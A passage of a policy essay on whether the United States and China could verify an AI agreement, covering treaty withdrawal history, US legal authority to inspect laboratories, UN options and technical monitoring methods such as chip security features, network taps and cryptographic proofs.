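The case for an opening is that Chinese terms became more practical after the summit. Yuyuantantian had earlier made a demand whose fulfilment only Beijing could judge. In October it instead raised questions that negotiators can answer, such as how quickly each side must report an incident. China Economic Net's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a commentary in the state press, discussed building rules together and set no preconditions. According to Xinhua, the foreign ministry also set none when it confirmed the dialogue in May.

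Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls in the Biden administration, thinks China treats the American desire for talks as a chance to extract concessions that would help it close the gap, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. The August condition would suit that purpose, because Beijing could always declare the American proof inadequate. But slow preparation is weak evidence of stalling, since Bloomberg reported that in July Chinese officials were still seeking clarity on the agenda, partly to decide whom to send.

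Intelligence is another plausible motive. Chinese officials fear that Anthropic's Mythos could become a weapon against their country and question why the company denies China access to it, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. Inspecting Anthropic might give them some of the knowledge they cannot get by buying access. But the audit requested in the August post would be done by a third party, and Beijing would learn little about how Mythos works if the auditor published only a finding of compliance.

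Beijing's behaviour in negotiations would help to distinguish these motives. A government that wanted an agreement would say in advance what proof it would accept, and would keep to that standard once the United States met it. New conditions after each American concession would suggest that Beijing was trying to delay. If Chinese negotiators rejected neutral auditors and insisted that their own experts see raw code or weights when the rule did not require it, they would probably be seeking information. Beijing would probably judge American negotiators the same way.

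Washington could try reciprocal obligations at little risk by proposing that one auditor, acceptable to both governments, examine Claude Code and a comparable Chinese programming tool against the same checklist. The two governments would write the checklist together and publish the same kinds of findings about each product. This would answer the complaint in the August post without exposing anyone's weights or training data. If Beijing refused, it would be hard to believe that unequal treatment was its main objection. If it agreed, a Chinese AI company would undergo an outside check under jointly written rules for the first time, though the check would cover only a product already on sale.

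## Whether China could rely on a binding American commitment

Neither country would lose much if a joint audit of two programming tools broke down halfway. A limit on training runs is riskier, because a country that kept to it for two years could be far behind soon after the other one left. Reciprocal rules set out what each side must do while an agreement lasts, but they are of little use to China if the United States can drop them at any time.

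The existing arrangements would be easy to drop. Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the September dialogue and incident channel bind neither government. An American president who wanted to promise more could choose a treaty, an executive agreement or a firmer political commitment.

### Easier to leave than to join

A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 senators can always block one. In 1999, the Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty, with 48 senators in favor and 51 opposed.

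Leaving a treaty is much easier than joining one. The US Constitution has no rule on withdrawal, and presidents have treated withdrawal as their own decision. The Senate approved the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty with Moscow by 93 votes to 5 in 1988. Trump ended American participation in 2019 with six months' notice and no vote, after accusing Russia of breaking the treaty with a new cruise missile. He also complained that China, which had never joined, could build such missiles freely.

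Beijing once benefited from the same presidential power, when Jimmy Carter recognised the People's Republic and ended the American defence treaty with Taiwan. Members of Congress sued, and in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding whether Carter had needed Congress's approval.

Executive agreements avoid the two-thirds Senate vote that treaties require. Some rest on a law passed by simple majorities in both houses, and that law stays in force until Congress repeals it. Others rest on the president's authority alone. Barack Obama joined the Paris Agreement on climate change without seeking the Senate's approval, at a ceremony with Xi Jinping in Hangzhou in September 2016. The United States left in November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again in January 2026.

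A political commitment has no legal force. The 2015 deal that limited Iran's nuclear programme was a political commitment, and China was a party to it. Trump withdrew the United States from it in May 2018.

Congress can try to make it harder for a president to leave a treaty. A December 2023 law bars the president from taking the United States out of NATO without a two-thirds vote in the Senate or an act of Congress. No court has tested it, and the first Trump administration did not comply with a weaker restriction. In 2020 it gave notice that the United States would leave the Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. A law required the administration to notify Congress 120 days beforehand, but it did not, and the Justice Department later called the requirement unconstitutional.

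### The record as Beijing might read it

The Iran deal is the most relevant of these cases to AI verification because inspectors were at work and had found Iran in compliance. The day after Trump announced the American withdrawal, the head of the IAEA confirmed that Iran was carrying out its nuclear commitments. The United States reimposed sanctions anyway, and later punished Chinese companies for shipping and buying Iranian oil. A Chinese analyst could conclude that passing inspections does not stop the United States from abandoning an agreement.

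In June 2025, American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites, all of which Iran had declared to the IAEA. An official in Beijing who had to approve a list of China's largest data centres might well worry that the list could help the United States choose targets. However, China has nuclear weapons and is in far less danger of such an attack, and Western intelligence had found one of the Iranian sites, Fordow, before Iran declared it.

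The United States has also rejected verification while an agreement was still being negotiated. In July 2001, after more than six years of talks on a protocol to check compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, it said it could not support the draft. It argued that the inspections would not catch violators and would endanger national security and confidential business information. Like an AI agreement, the protocol would have opened to inspection parts of a commercial industry that held valuable secrets and in which the United States led the world. China also had objections to the draft, but after the American refusal it did not have to decide whether to accept it.

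Chinese officials cite this record. When the INF Treaty ended, foreign ministry spokeswoman Hua Chunying accused Washington of ignoring its commitments to gain a one-sided military advantage. In June 2022 the ministry published a long rebuttal of American criticism that listed the withdrawals from the Paris Agreement, the Iran deal and the INF Treaty. These complaints are about American conduct in general, while the Chinese terms for AI cooperation set out by Yuyuantantian, Cai Cuihong and People's Daily focus on even-handed rules and trade restrictions. It is therefore an inference, though a reasonable one, that Beijing would hesitate over AI inspections because a later president might end them.

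Despite withdrawing from other agreements, the United States has stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1970 and the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997. It finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in July 2023, 11 years late but under international inspection. Both agreements have had bipartisan support, and neither required the United States to give up something that a later president badly wanted back. A cap on frontier AI might not share these advantages.

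### Who could open an American laboratory

Even a president who intended to stay in an agreement would need legal power to make private companies admit inspectors, and Trump has shown little interest in acquiring it. Reports of his speech in Shenzhen on 19 November differ on one word. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", which would cover an inspection treaty. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), based on White House pool reports, quotes him as saying "robust regulation" instead, which would cover domestic rules as well. Both quote him as saying he would not allow anything to "control and stifle" the technology.

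His administration nevertheless controls the release of frontier models more tightly than that speech implies. An executive order of 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a voluntary framework for testing the most capable models before release. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified assessment of their hacking ability. The order says it does not authorise mandatory licensing. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that it could not lawfully have done so, since it invokes no statute. A future president could also revoke the order in a day. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), some of the tasks it sets resemble those in Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump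 rescinded on the day he returned to office.

In June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to ban foreign users from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban chaotic, and in practice it took the models away from the American public too. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and it waited until July for permission to launch the model widely. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also calls the result a de facto licensing regime.

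Export controls would be of limited use for verification because they let Washington keep people away from a model, whereas an inspection agreement would require it to let people in. Under US export law, showing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export even on American soil, so Chinese inspectors might need a licence to look at a model. The Commerce Department could grant one, but a licence would not oblige the company to show them the model. The voluntary framework does not provide a clearer basis for inspections. The administration finalised it in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders do not know whether it would prevent companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

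Congress could supply the missing power. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), three bills on frontier AI would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The bills differ in who would do the checking.

| Measure | Position in early December 2026 | Who checks the laboratories | Power to open them to agreed checks |
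|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary framework | In use, unpublished | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | None over a developer that refuses |
| Export controls | Used in June | Nobody | None; they only restrict access |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill | Independent verification organisations | Some, through audits, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Independent verification organisations | Strong for models awaiting release |
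| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Strongest, because it also covers models used only internally |

The SAFE AI Act would come closest to what a treaty on pacing needs. It would let the government set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require human oversight of AI research, so American officials could enforce a limit that Washington had agreed to with Beijing. Two Democrats and a Republican released an outline of the act on the day Trump spoke in Shenzhen. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Don Beyer, one of the Democrats, said they were still seeking advice on the text.

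Most of the act's measures would start 18 months after it became law. If Trump signed it in June 2027, they would begin in December 2028, a few weeks before the next president took office.

The thresholds in these bills might not match a treaty's either. The July version of *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would ban training runs a hundred times smaller, so an American regulator using the bill's definition would miss many of the runs the treaty bans.

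As Hashim and colleagues describe them, none of the three bills gives foreign or international inspectors a right of entry. Congress would have to add one, as it did for chemical weapons. The 1998 law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets American officials obtain warrants when a company refuses to admit international inspectors. But it also lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, a right the convention itself does not contain, and it forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad. China would have reason to expect similar exceptions in an American law on AI inspections, and to write matching ones into its own.

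The chance of legislation has improved since the autumn. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. The Democrats won the November midterm elections and will take control of Congress in January. The law firm WilmerHale expects more congressional oversight of AI companies (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). Trump could still veto any of the bills, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in both houses.

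The administration is meanwhile extending its informal control over frontier developers. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has told them to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Companies that already had outside auditors would find an international inspection less disruptive, even though those auditors would not be working under a treaty.

### Why Washington doubts a Chinese promise

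American officials have their own reasons for distrust, because China has suspended talks on one subject to protest about another. In November 2023 the two countries held their first talks on nuclear arms control in several years. On 17 July 2024 the Chinese foreign ministry announced that it had suspended discussion of a second round because the United States kept selling weapons to Taiwan, though nobody had accused Washington of breaking a promise about nuclear weapons. In August 2022 China had also halted climate talks and several military channels after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan.

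The United States will almost certainly sell weapons to Taiwan again. If China treated AI inspections as it treated the arms control talks, the inspections could stop when tension was highest and both governments most needed the information. China's suspension of the talks is weaker evidence of how it would treat a treaty, though, because it had not committed to a second round. China kept receiving chemical weapons inspectors throughout both disputes.

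A broken promise would be more worrying than a suspended meeting. In September 2015 Xi and Obama agreed that neither government would hack companies for commercial advantage or knowingly support others who did. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of this kind of hacking again, which Beijing denied. The agreement included no way to verify compliance, so each government could only assert its own account.

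China's political system adds to the suspicion. An American president who wants to abandon a commitment usually has to say so publicly, and Congress, the courts and the press will argue about it. The Communist Party could ignore a commitment without telling anyone, and a Chinese court or newspaper would be unlikely to expose it. Beijing therefore has more reason to worry about open American withdrawal than about secret cheating, which is Washington's main worry about China.

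### Catching a cheat and keeping a partner

Verification deals much better with secret cheating than with open withdrawal, because inspectors cannot stop a state from giving notice and leaving an agreement. Inspectors who count chips and check training records reduce Washington's need to trust Chinese declarations. They also reduce Beijing's need to trust American declarations, which could be wrong if an American company hid a training run from its own government.

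Leaving the agreement would also help the United States more than China. In the earlier example, the United States has 10 units of compute and China has 2, and the agreement limits each to 2. A model that takes a year to train under that ceiling needs 24 unit-months of compute. If the agreement ended, the United States could train it in about two and a half months with all its chips, while China would still need a year. The four months' notice that Finke recommends would warn China, but without a supply of new chips China could do little in response.

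If the United States withdrew from an agreement, it could restart its idle chips, but China could not take back what inspectors had learned about the size, location and equipment of its data centres. Inspections of American data centres would give Beijing lasting knowledge too, though much of it would concern an industry that already publishes more about its construction plans than China's does.

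Negotiators could make leaving an agreement less attractive in several ways. They could move idle chips to a third country, where restarting them would take months and be visible to everyone. If the United States eased its chip restrictions in return for a limit, it could deliver some of the chips early, and China would keep them if the United States left. The two sides could also release sensitive information in stages, so that neither had disclosed much by the time a new president reviewed the agreement.

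Another approach would rely on companies' interest in keeping access to foreign markets. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, proposes that authorised auditors test models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, using standards set by a neutral technical body. The United States would require certification for any model that American platforms host, including Chinese open models, and China might adopt a similar rule. Developers that had paid for certification would have a reason to lobby against abandoning it. The tests would miss systems that a company never released, so they could support a rule on dangerous products but not a cap on training.

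American preparations for verification could make Beijing more suspicious. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends using the bilateral dialogue to prepare verification measures and building a data centre that outsiders can fully verify. It also wants intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring foreign compute without permission, and tighter chip controls to extend the American lead. These measures are sensible for Washington, which could still monitor China if Beijing suspended inspections. But China would be negotiating with a country that was preparing to do well without the agreement, and it would probably want similar protection before it opened a data centre to inspectors.

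## Whether United Nations auspices would help

An agreement between only the United States and China would end as soon as either withdrew. Putting it under the United Nations would give other governments a stake in the agreement and a reason to object if an American president decided to withdraw, though it could not stop the president from doing so.

### Why Beijing prefers the UN

Chinese officials have wanted a UN role in AI for several years. In October 2023, the foreign ministry supported discussions within the UN on an international institution to govern AI, according to MIRI. In *Remarks at the Convening on AI and Human Development*, Sun (2026), the ministry's coordinator for AI affairs, called the UN "the main channel for global AI governance". A year earlier, Deputy Foreign Minister Ma (2025) had made the case on grounds of equality, saying in *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister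 of Foreign Affairs* that global AI governance "cannot become the exclusive purview of wealthy nations".

Every country has one vote in the UN General Assembly, whereas Western governments run many of the other forums on AI. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) reports a UN advisory body's finding that 118 of the 193 member states, mostly developing countries, had no part in seven major AI governance initiatives. China is not in the G7, where the United States has done much of its work on AI principles. Fu Cong, who said in 2020 that China would join nuclear talks if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level, is now China's ambassador to the UN. In December 2024 he told the Security Council that a small number of countries should not determine how the world governs AI (China Daily, *China's ambassador urges equitable access to bridge North-South divide*,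 2024).

China also expects support from developing countries, though it cannot count on all of them. In November 2026 an Assembly committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Zambia abstained because poorer countries lacked secure funding to take part in the next UN dialogue on AI. The 79 votes were 58 per cent of those cast for or against, which was enough in committee, but the full Assembly requires a two-thirds majority for what the UN Charter calls important questions, including recommendations on peace and security.

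In the Security Council, China has a veto as one of the five permanent members.

None of this shows that Beijing wants UN inspectors. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework, but such oversight could consist of an annual conference, without inspections. Neither Sun nor Ma mentioned inspection. In September, the leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures, but neither China nor the United States supported the call, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*. Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło (2026), in *Framing AI at the UN*, consider China's language on AI at the UN deliberately vague.

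Beijing does not insist on using the UN for everything. Asked on 28 September whether the new dialogue with Washington marked a change of position, Guo Jiakun repeated that the UN should be the main channel and added that China was also willing to use the bilateral one, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026).

China has accepted inspections without the UN. Under a 1997 treaty, China, Russia and three Central Asian states inspect one another's forces near their shared borders. In 2022, after years of refusal, Chinese authorities let American accounting inspectors examine the audit files of Chinese companies in Hong Kong, because US stock exchanges would otherwise have had to expel the companies. UN auspices might make checks easier for Beijing to accept, but these cases suggest that it can accept them without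 the UN if it has a strong enough interest in doing so.

### Four things "UN auspices" could mean

The phrase covers arrangements that would give China very different amounts of control.

| Arrangement | Who appoints inspectors | Who judges violations | What China could block |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly mandate | The Secretary-General, from experts nominated by governments | The experts report facts, and the Assembly can only recommend a response | Entry to China, but not the mandate |
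| Security Council mandate | A chief inspector approved by the Council | The Council | The mandate, its renewal and any penalty |
| Independent agency linked to the UN | The agency's director, though the host can refuse individuals | A board of member states | Individual inspectors and any Security Council penalty, but not the board's verdict |
| Bilateral deal registered with the UN | Each government appoints its own | Each government, after talks in a joint commission | Any joint finding against it |

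The General Assembly can create a body against China's wishes but cannot make China admit it. In December 2016 the Assembly set up a team to collect evidence of war crimes in Syria, although China and Russia voted against doing so. The Syrian government refused to cooperate, so the team worked from abroad until that government fell in 2024. On AI, the Assembly has so far created a scientific panel and a global dialogue, neither of which can demand access to a laboratory. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* describes the resolution that created them.

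The Security Council can order a country to admit inspectors, as it did with Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. But those inspections gave Beijing a reason to distrust UN inspectors. Governments lent staff to the first inspection body, and in January 1999 American officials admitted that US spies had worked undercover on its teams. The Council replaced it with a body that employed its own inspectors. China abstained on the resolution but had some say in who led the new body, joining Russia and France in objecting to the Secretary-General's first candidate.

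A Council mandate can also be much milder. Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, obliges all states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from non-state groups, and a committee without inspectors reviews their reports on compliance. Fu stressed the need for multilateralism at a briefing on this committee in March, according to China Daily's *China calls for global cooperation on non-proliferation* (2026). A similar committee for AI would fit China's stated concern about misuse by non-state actors, but it would have to take national reports largely on trust.

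An independent agency would probably resemble the IAEA, where China sits on the board but can be outvoted. In June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations by 19 votes to 3, with China among the three. An agency's members can also take up work that a veto has stopped in the Security Council. After Russia vetoed the renewal of a UN team that identified the users of chemical weapons in Syria, the OPCW's members voted in 2018 to let their own staff do that work, a decision China still objects to. A new AI agency would also need a founding treaty, and such an agency has little support even within the UN. According to Camp and Bachman, a 2024 UN report recommended an AI office under the Secretary-General but did not endorse an agency on the IAEA model.

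Registering an AI agreement with the UN would add less than any other form of UN involvement. The UN Charter requires member states to register their treaties, and a country cannot rely on an unregistered treaty before a UN body. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to register the INF Treaty, but their own inspectors verified compliance and a joint commission handled complaints. Registration alone would give China few of the benefits it sees in the UN, but it would be the easiest option for Washington to accept.

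### The veto problem

The veto would protect China from a Council decision against it, and it would protect the United States just as well. The Council could therefore punish any country for breaking an AI agreement except the two that matter most. (The Charter tells parties to a dispute not to vote on its peaceful settlement, but that rule does not cover sanctions, and Council members have seldom applied it.)

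How much the veto matters depends on what it applies to. The Council could hardly force a nuclear power to close a data centre even if nobody had a veto. If China broke an agreement, the realistic penalties would come from Washington, which could resume its own training runs or tighten chip controls, and China could respond to an American breach in similar ways. To respond, each government would need evidence more than a UN resolution. A veto over punishment is therefore tolerable, but a veto over sending inspectors or publishing their findings is not, because it would let either government keep that evidence from the other. An AI agreement could avoid this by authorising inspections in advance, so that each visit did not need a new Council vote.

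A Security Council mandate that expires is also at risk, because any permanent member can veto its renewal. From 2009 a panel of experts monitored UN sanctions on North Korea, and the Council had to renew it every year. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal while China abstained, and the panel closed. If a mandate for AI inspections also needed renewal, Russia, Britain or France could end the inspections even if both Washington and Beijing wanted to keep them.

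When the Security Council endorsed the Iran nuclear deal in 2015, it included a way around the veto. Earlier UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so no permanent member could use its veto to block them. China voted for this arrangement, but when Britain, France and Germany used it to restore the sanctions ten years later, China and Russia called the move legally invalid. Beijing is unlikely to accept a similar mechanism that could be used against China.

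### Washington does not want global rules

UN auspices may also conflict with another Chinese condition, that any rules must bind the United States. In his speech to the General Assembly on 22 September, Trump called proposals for international oversight of AI a "globalist scheme", Roytburg reported. The next day the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned there that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). China called for shared governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

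The United States opposes even United Nations bodies that have no power over anyone. When the General Assembly approved the 40 members of its scientific panel in February, only the United States and Paraguay voted against, according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026). In June a State Department official proposed partnerships among free-market economies as an alternative to a global framework, according to Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). Such partnerships would presumably exclude China.

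The Biden administration took a different view, and in 2024 the United States and China supported each other's AI resolutions in the General Assembly. A later president might return to that approach, although supporting a non-binding resolution commits a country to far less than admitting UN inspectors.

Without the United States, a UN inspection system would mainly inspect China. The UN's scientific panel estimated that the United States controls about three-quarters of the computing power in the leading AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, according to The Next Web (2026). If every country except the United States joined, China would have about 60 per cent of the computing power under inspection, and most of the world's computing power would be exempt. This would not meet the condition of reciprocity that Chinese officials and scholars have repeatedly set.

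If Beijing had to choose, it would value binding the United States more than having the UN run the inspections. Chinese calls for UN governance therefore commit it to little at present, because Beijing can expect Washington to refuse and never has to say what access it would grant. An offer that did not depend on American agreement would be a more convincing sign that China would accept verification. Beijing could, for example, open one commercial data centre to UN experts for a trial, much as it volunteered some civilian reactors for IAEA safeguards.

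### Too many members and too few inspectors

Both powers might worry that the UN would share their secrets with too many governments. An inspection report explaining how testers got a model to design a pathogen, for example, would be too dangerous to give to all 193 member states. A similar problem arose in December 2002, when Iraq handed over a declaration of about 12,000 pages on its weapons programmes. The five permanent members of the Security Council received the full text, and the ten elected members received a version without the passages that might help somebody build a weapon. Syria, then an elected member, protested. An AI inspectorate would probably need the same kind of restriction, which would undercut the equality that makes the UN attractive to developing countries.

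The UN has few people who could do the work. The scientific panel includes two Americans and two Chinese, according to The Republic, but its job is to assess research. Inspectors would need to understand how large training runs work, and most people with recent experience of such runs work for American or Chinese companies. Borrowing them would repeat a problem from the Iraq inspections, where some borrowed staff also served their own government. The UN Scientific Advisory Board acknowledges that a third party that everyone trusts may be hard to find, and sees this as a reason to develop hardware that can verify a training run with less need for an auditor.

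### Could the UN endorse checks by the two powers?

One reply to these objections is that the UN need not inspect anything. Chinese and American inspectors could check each other's data centres, and their governments could report the results to the Security Council or the General Assembly, which would endorse the arrangement. Since the two countries hold about 90 per cent of the leading computing power, these inspections would cover most of what a global inspectorate would want to see. The Center on International Cooperation suggests that the September incident agreement and the UN's own processes might eventually converge.

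UN endorsement would help Beijing politically by letting it present a deal with its rival as a service to the world. Endorsement would also make it somewhat more embarrassing for Washington to withdraw, though the Security Council's endorsement of the Iran nuclear deal did not stop Trump from withdrawing.

Other countries might see a bilateral agreement that sought their endorsement as a closed club. Chinese scholars have warned against such clubs, and Cai Cuihong's principle of openness would require giving developing countries a real role. Jiang and Jiang (2026), in *The United Nations as the “Main Channel” for Global Artificial Intelligence Governance*, describe the UN as the body with the most potential to connect fragmented efforts. They also acknowledge its limits and recommend "differentiated approaches", which seems to leave room for a bilateral agreement within a wider UN process.

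The two powers could open the arrangement to other countries without sharing their secrets. They could let others join on the same terms, or invite observers from countries without frontier laboratories to confirm that inspections took place. The UN could also organise the checking of the monitoring equipment. The UN Scientific Advisory Board argues that several countries would need to audit such devices to show that they contain no back doors. Engineers could audit sample devices before installation, without having to enter a laboratory. Shared audits would also address Chinese suspicion of hardware that only Americans have handled.

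The next UN dialogue on AI, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, would be an obvious place to propose this. But the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) notes that the UN's universal membership pushes its discussions towards the lowest common denominator. The United States and China would therefore probably have to work out the details first.

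China has also founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, which launched in July with 29 signatories, according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026). Ma had said he expected it and the UN dialogue to reinforce each other. The organization would be a poor substitute for the UN in verifying an agreement between China and the United States, because neither government would trust an inspectorate founded by the other.

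## Whether a narrow technical scope would make monitoring acceptable

A government will admit inspectors more readily if they can learn very little, whoever employs them. Many proposals for checking frontier AI therefore offer a narrow scope, which can mean two things. Monitoring can cover only a few subjects, such as whether a model can carry out a cyberattack or help someone make a pathogen. Each check can also reveal very little, perhaps only that a training run stayed below a limit.

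A narrow scope does not always make monitoring less intrusive. Someone testing a single model for knowledge of pathogens may want access to the model's weights, which are often the developer's most valuable secret. By contrast, a cap on training compute applies to every large model a country builds, but a verifier could in principle confirm compliance from a few numbers.

### Two Chinese arguments for narrow work

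Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University wants the two governments to start with only a few subjects. In an August 2026 essay for *Foreign Policy*, Xiao divided the risks of frontier AI into misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions of advanced systems, and wider effects such as job losses. Xiao thought misuse was the most promising area for early cooperation, beginning with cyberattacks and biological weapons. The governments could agree on which kinds of critical infrastructure to protect and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable cyber activities. For malfunctions, Xiao proposed a joint technical working group that would meet regularly.

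Experts from both countries already discuss many of these issues, so Xiao considers the main obstacles "less technical than political". The essay suggests avoiding new sanctions or technology restrictions just before talks, but does not propose that either country check the other. A negative list for cyberattacks would also be hard to verify. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, says that states often cannot discover who is attacking them online.

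Such work could still be useful. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects the most important decisions to be made inside each country, but argues that engagement can make systems safer and show each side what precautions the other takes.

Dong Ting, an associate professor at the same Tsinghua centre as Xiao, is more concerned with how much each check reveals. Dong (2026), in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, rejects the common advice to build trust before cooperating, because Cold War arms control did not wait for trust. In Dong's proposal, third parties would run replicable tests of a model's most dangerous capabilities. After release, the system would keep tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did. Developers would use cryptography to prove these facts to outsiders without exposing the model's weights or data. Dong concludes that verification must be "continuous, independent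 and jointly designed".

This is one scholar's opinion, in an article that also accuses Washington of using safety standards as industrial policy. But Dong accepts that a safety pledge without outside verification does little to reassure the other side, something no Chinese official has said about AI. The proposal also partly answers Cai Cuihong's objection to intrusive audits, because a verifier would not need to see a model's weights or data if the cryptography works as Dong hopes. Dong discusses only models, not counting chips or monitoring data centres.

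### Why a narrow rule can need wide monitoring

Baker and colleagues break verification down into four tasks. The verifier has to establish:

- that the developer's declared computing work happened as described
- that this work complied with the rule
- that the declared data centres did no other large job
- that the country has no large undeclared data centres.

A cheat has to defeat only one of these checks, so the whole arrangement is about as strong as the weakest of them.

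Some rules need fewer checks. If developers promise to run a certain safety test on each model they release, the verifier mainly has to confirm that they ran it on the right model and check the result. A limit on how many chips a country owns requires finding all the chips but not learning what they do. A promise never to train a certain kind of model requires all four checks, because the forbidden work could be happening anywhere. A ban on models that can design pathogens, though narrow in scope, could therefore need more monitoring than a limit on chips.

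Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to carry out the checks. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, devices that tap the network between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The others are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence.

In a November 2026 paper on US-China verification, Shih and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western authors, sort the methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches. Interviews and outside tests fit most naturally under oversight, cryptography under proof, and chips and monitoring devices under infrastructure. The group sees the three approaches as complementary and says the mechanisms vary in maturity.

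### Security features inside the chip

A chip with a feature called secure boot starts only with approved system software. When a developer trains a model on the chip, this software records which code and data went in and which model came out. The chip signs the record with a secret key it holds, and the verifier checks the signature.

Confidential computing, a related feature, lets two parties compute on their secret data together without revealing it to each other. The developer supplies an encrypted model and the verifier supplies an encrypted test. Both parties have read the program that will run the test on the model, and the chip lets only that program access the decrypted model and test. The program's only output may be "pass" or "fail".

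OpenMined, a non-profit, has demonstrated the technique on a small scale with the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, each keeping its own data private. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) considers it probably good enough for commercial models, but would not rely on it to withstand a determined effort by the United States or China to break it.

Baker and colleagues caution that individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips, and that manufacturers can rarely repair a hardware flaw after production. Replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that confidential computing on AI chips did not yet cover jobs shared among several chips, and a frontier training run uses thousands.

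On-chip features could be used fairly soon to test one finished model, but not for rival states to verify each other's frontier training runs.

### Separate monitoring devices

A network tap sits on the cables between chips or servers and records a random sample of the data passing through. The tap can store just a fingerprint, a short string of characters calculated from the data, so that a verifier can't read the data itself. The developer later supplies what it says is the original data to a sealed facility, where computers recalculate the fingerprints and rerun part of the work. The verifier learns whether everything matches, while the model and data stay in the facility.

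*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a gateway that would do this. Engineers have also begun to build equipment. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the firm is preparing a pilot with taps on one rack of Nvidia H200s. Another company, Lucid Computing, operates a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the mechanisms and publishes the results, including failures. Both companies have an interest in presenting the field as promising, and Amodo's single rack is far smaller than a data centre with 100,000 chips.

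Estimates of how soon such devices could be ready vary. Harack and colleagues think that developing and deploying simple ones might take only several months of focused work, though they leave open how difficult and expensive a large network would be. Baker and colleagues note that a tap that captures all traffic between chips would require changes to proprietary hardware next to those chips. Taps placed further away are easier to install but capture less of the traffic.

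Power meters reveal less than taps. They show how hard the chips are working, and the pattern may suggest whether the chips are training a model or answering users' questions, but the code and data stay hidden. The meters are ordinary equipment, but converting electricity use into a reliable count of operations is difficult because the relationship changes with the type of work, the temperature and the cooling system.

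### Cryptographic proofs

The fingerprints that a tap stores are a type of cryptographic commitment. A fingerprint doesn't reveal a file's contents, but it no longer matches if anyone changes the file.

A developer could commit to its code, its data and the state of the model at many points during training. The verifier would then randomly choose a few stretches of training between those points and have them rerun. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes such a protocol, in which secure hardware reruns selected blocks of the computation and compares the results with the record.

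Random selection reduces how much a verifier has to check. If a developer falsified 1 per cent of the recorded stretches of training, a verifier who checked 300 at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one false one. However, these checks would confirm only that the recorded training took place, and the developer could have trained another model without recording it.

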